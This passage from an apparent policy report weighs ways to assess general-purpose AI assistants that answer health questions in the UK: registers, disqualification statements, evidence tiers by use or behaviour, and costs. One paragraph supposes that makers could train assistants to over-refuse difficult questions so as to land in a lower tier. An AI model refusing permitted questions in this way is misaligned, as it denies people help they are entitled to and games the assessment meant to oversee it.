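Participants in the MHRA's February 2026 workshop discussed lighter measures that would leave assistants outside device law, according to the *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. One was a register of AI products that are used in health but are not devices. Another was a disqualification statement, in which a company publishes why it concluded that its product does not qualify as a device.

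A company that publishes such a statement makes a claim that others can check. It might say that its assistant gives only general information and directs urgent questions to emergency services. A researcher could then put 50 urgent questions to the assistant and publish the results, much as Weissman and colleagues tested whether models followed their instructions. If the assistant regularly recommended doses, the company would have to change the product or the statement. A useful statement would also include the company's count of health conversations, since the number of people asking about medicines is relevant to whether "general information" is a fair description.

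The register would give the MHRA, NICE and the public a list of products and people to contact about them. If it recorded model versions and the dates of major changes, it would also help incident investigators. It would be fairly cheap, because companies already know most of what they would need to enter.

Someone would have to decide which companies must register. A rule covering every product people use for health questions would include search engines and perhaps spreadsheets. A threshold, such as a million people in the UK asking about health each month, would help, but only the companies could tell whether they had reached it. The MHRA also has no power to make a company register or publish a statement if its product isn't a medical device. A voluntary register would probably attract careful companies and those that hope to sell to the NHS, but it might miss the products that most need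 watching.

### Tiers by use or by behaviour

Assigning tiers to uses would keep more of the ESF, but someone would have to list the uses. A public body could draw up the list from usage data, starting with common and dangerous uses such as explaining test results, deciding whether to see a doctor and asking about medicines. It could publish perhaps 20 uses, each with a population, a comparator and a tier, and revise the list every year. A developer or university could then test how well an assistant explains diabetes medicines to carers, and it would be clear what the result covered.

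A list of 20 uses would omit most of what people ask, but a well-chosen list could still cover much of the serious risk. A company might improve its answers only for the listed uses, but testing the assistant with random questions from outside the list would make this easier to detect.

To apply Liu and Liu's idea of assigning tiers by behaviour, an assessor could write questions for each of NICE's groups, ask each one several times, and note whether the assistant explains, recommends, diagnoses or treats. The assistant's tier would be the highest one its answers regularly reached, regardless of any disclaimer. An outsider could run the test without the company's help.

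Almost every leading assistant would probably fall into tier C, which would show that it needed serious evidence but not which study to do. Behaviour is therefore a better basis for deciding whether to assess an assistant than for choosing the evidence. Makers might also train their assistants to refuse difficult questions to get a lower tier. The FDA's proposal to count excessive refusal as a failure would reduce that incentive.

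NICE has published no tier for general-purpose assistants, and no social care body seems to have proposed one. The MHRA's new device definition will probably influence the next version of the ESF. NICE's planned framework for social care could cover the assistants that care workers use to draft plans and letters. If it covers only products sold for social care, it will leave out general-purpose assistants, as the current ESF does.

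Patients told the Commission that they want to know when AI is used in their care. A care home could tell residents when staff use Copilot to draft their care plans, whether or not the home bought the software. It can adopt this rule without waiting for a new tier.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | What an assessor examines | Source of evidence | Reason to reassess | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
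| National Commission | A medical device and how a service uses it | Manufacturer and healthcare provider | Planned changes, or problems that monitoring finds | MHRA, with stronger penalties |
| FDA discussion paper | Each function of the finished device | Manufacturer, with independent graders | A change to the product or its model, or declining performance | FDA, for devices |
| Register and disqualification statements | The maker's reasons for staying outside device law | Maker | A new function, claim or model, if the rules require it | None at present |
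| Tiers by use | One use in a defined population | Maker or outside researchers | A new model, or evidence that people use it differently | A buyer, if there is one |
| Tiers by behaviour | The answers an assistant gives | Anyone with access to it | Each new model | None without a new law |

The proposals with strong enforcement apply to medical devices, while those that could cover the carer's assistant depend on the company complying voluntarily. A broader device definition would be the exception, since it could extend the MHRA's powers to some assistants. Parliament could also create a separate duty for any company whose product handles many health conversations, whatever its stated purpose. This duty could start with publication and testing, without requiring approval before release.

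Outsiders can test an assistant's behaviour much more easily than they can find out what happens to its users, so an outside body could start with behaviour and a short list of uses while the MHRA works on the definition. But it would need legal powers to obtain conversation records or require a correction.

Under any of these proposals, an assessor could repeat a fixed test for each new model but could not repeat a trial with patients, so they would need a rule for deciding which older results still apply. One possible rule is to keep relying on a trial if the new model does at least as well on the same test questions and asks for missing information at least as often. That would be a reasonable starting point, although nobody has shown that these measures predict how well people do.

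### Cost, access and false reassurance

Industry respondents told the Commission that heavy rules could hold back technologies that benefit patients. This concern is fair for a small company with one product, which may have to pay for a study before it earns anything, but weaker for the makers of the most popular assistants. If a clinician's time costs £100 an hour, the 1,250-hour review of risky conversations estimated above would cost £125,000 for each model, or £750,000 a year for a company that replaces its model every two months. A firm with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford that, but a start-up might not. The requirements should therefore grow with the number of users as well as the risk, and a shared examination would save each company from designing its own.

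A more serious objection is that people could lose access to assistants. If companies had to prove that every medical use was safe, some would block health questions or withhold features from Britain, as OpenAI did when it first launched ChatGPT Health. People who avoid their GP or cannot get an appointment would lose a source of help, and some would be worse off without it even if it made mistakes. But evidence tiers need not work as a licence. The ESF does not ban anything, and a body could publish test results for assistants while leaving people free to use the assistants. Officials could restrict only particular uses that tests showed to be dangerous, such as advice on changing insulin doses.

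This reply works only if publication changes behaviour. A company might ignore a poor result, and users might never see it. Publicity may still matter to firms that compete on health, and it would help NHS bodies decide which assistants to warn staff about. Publicity would probably not be enough for severe and repeated failures.

Tiers could also make people trust assistants too much. Someone who hears that an assistant has "met the standard for tier B" may not realise that tier B requires no evidence of effectiveness, or that the result was for last year's model. An entry in an official register could look like approval even if the register existed only to list products outside device law. Laypeople already struggle to notice differences in quality between chatbots, so an official label could influence them more than the answers do.

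A public body could reduce this risk by publishing results for each use, with the model tested and an expiry date, instead of giving the product an overall badge. A label such as "Tested in October 2026 for explaining diabetes medicines; not tested for emergencies" is clumsy, but a carer could understand it. Carers are unlikely to look it up when a relative is confused, so the assistant would have to show the warning at that moment. It is uncertain whether people would read the warning and act differently, but researchers could test this in a randomised study before anyone made such labels compulsory.
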